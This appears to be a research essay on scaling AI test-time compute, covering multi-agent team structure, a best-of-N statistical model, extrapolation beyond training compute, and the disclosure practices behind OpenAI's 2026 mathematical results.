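Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that agents did worse in one large team than in several smaller ones. They ran 100 agents based on Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours on tasks such as writing fast GPU code and formalizing proofs. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the two were compared.

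If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ samples is $\mu+\sigma a_N$, where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8) and teams of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). Since $a_{100}$ is about 2.51 and $a_{10}$ about 1.54, the formula predicts that 100 agents would reach a best score of 81.7 working alone and 92.1 working in ten teams. A single team of 100 would get no benefit from selection, because $a_1=0$.

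Wang and colleagues attribute the large teams' weakness to convergence on one solution. But each large team size had only one to five runs per task. The message index in the largest teams also listed only new and unread posts, so poor communication could explain some of the weakness.

### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

Long searches also raise the question of whether a model can benefit from more compute per task than it used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes two cases. In one, extra compute improves performance only up to the maximum the model used per task in training. In the other, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*, performance keeps rising beyond that point. To exclude rare outliers, Tillman sets the boundary at the level $N$ below which 99% of training compute was spent.

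The *ceiling* is the multiple of $N$ at which improvement stops. The *slope* is the actual gain beyond $N$ divided by the gain predicted by the earlier trend. For example, if a model scores 50% at $N$ and 60% at $100N$, but the trend predicted 70%, the slope at $100N$ is 0.5.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that laboratories began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can rarely check this because they do not know how much compute a model used per task in training. In an early open experiment, *s1* (2025) made a model continue reasoning after it would have stopped, which modestly raised its score from 15 to 17 of 30 competition problems. Prompting the model to use up to 512 steps overflowed its context window on 12 of the 30.

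Park and colleagues' teams kept improving for days, and Tillman expects multi-agent methods to raise both the limit on performance and the rate of improvement. Whether the teams' runs count as extrapolation depends on undisclosed details of the models' training.

### Disclosures about the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 mathematical results used very different amounts of search. Roughly 10,000 agents working at once produced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The run lasted 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). Testing whether communication between the agents mattered would require a run with the same number of isolated agents.

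In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) relays that almost all came from one agent with one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, a figure rarely reported for discovery systems, so about 9% led to a result.

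For the 42% of results with complete Lean proofs, the check on each formal statement is exact. OpenAI withdrew three other proofs or results from the collection and repaired 14. It published prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), came with a paper and "reasoning walkthroughs".

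OpenAI has not disclosed the prompts or the record of failed ideas for the other 362 results in the October release. Readers also cannot tell from the phrase "one agent with one prompt" how many times OpenAI ran that prompt before it worked, or how many approaches the agent tried and abandoned within a run.

In one case disclosed by Anthropic, an exchange between two agents produced the key idea for an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Park and colleagues cite this case and an Anthropic study in which cooperating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but mostly because they searched more widely. When both groups searched the same area, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.
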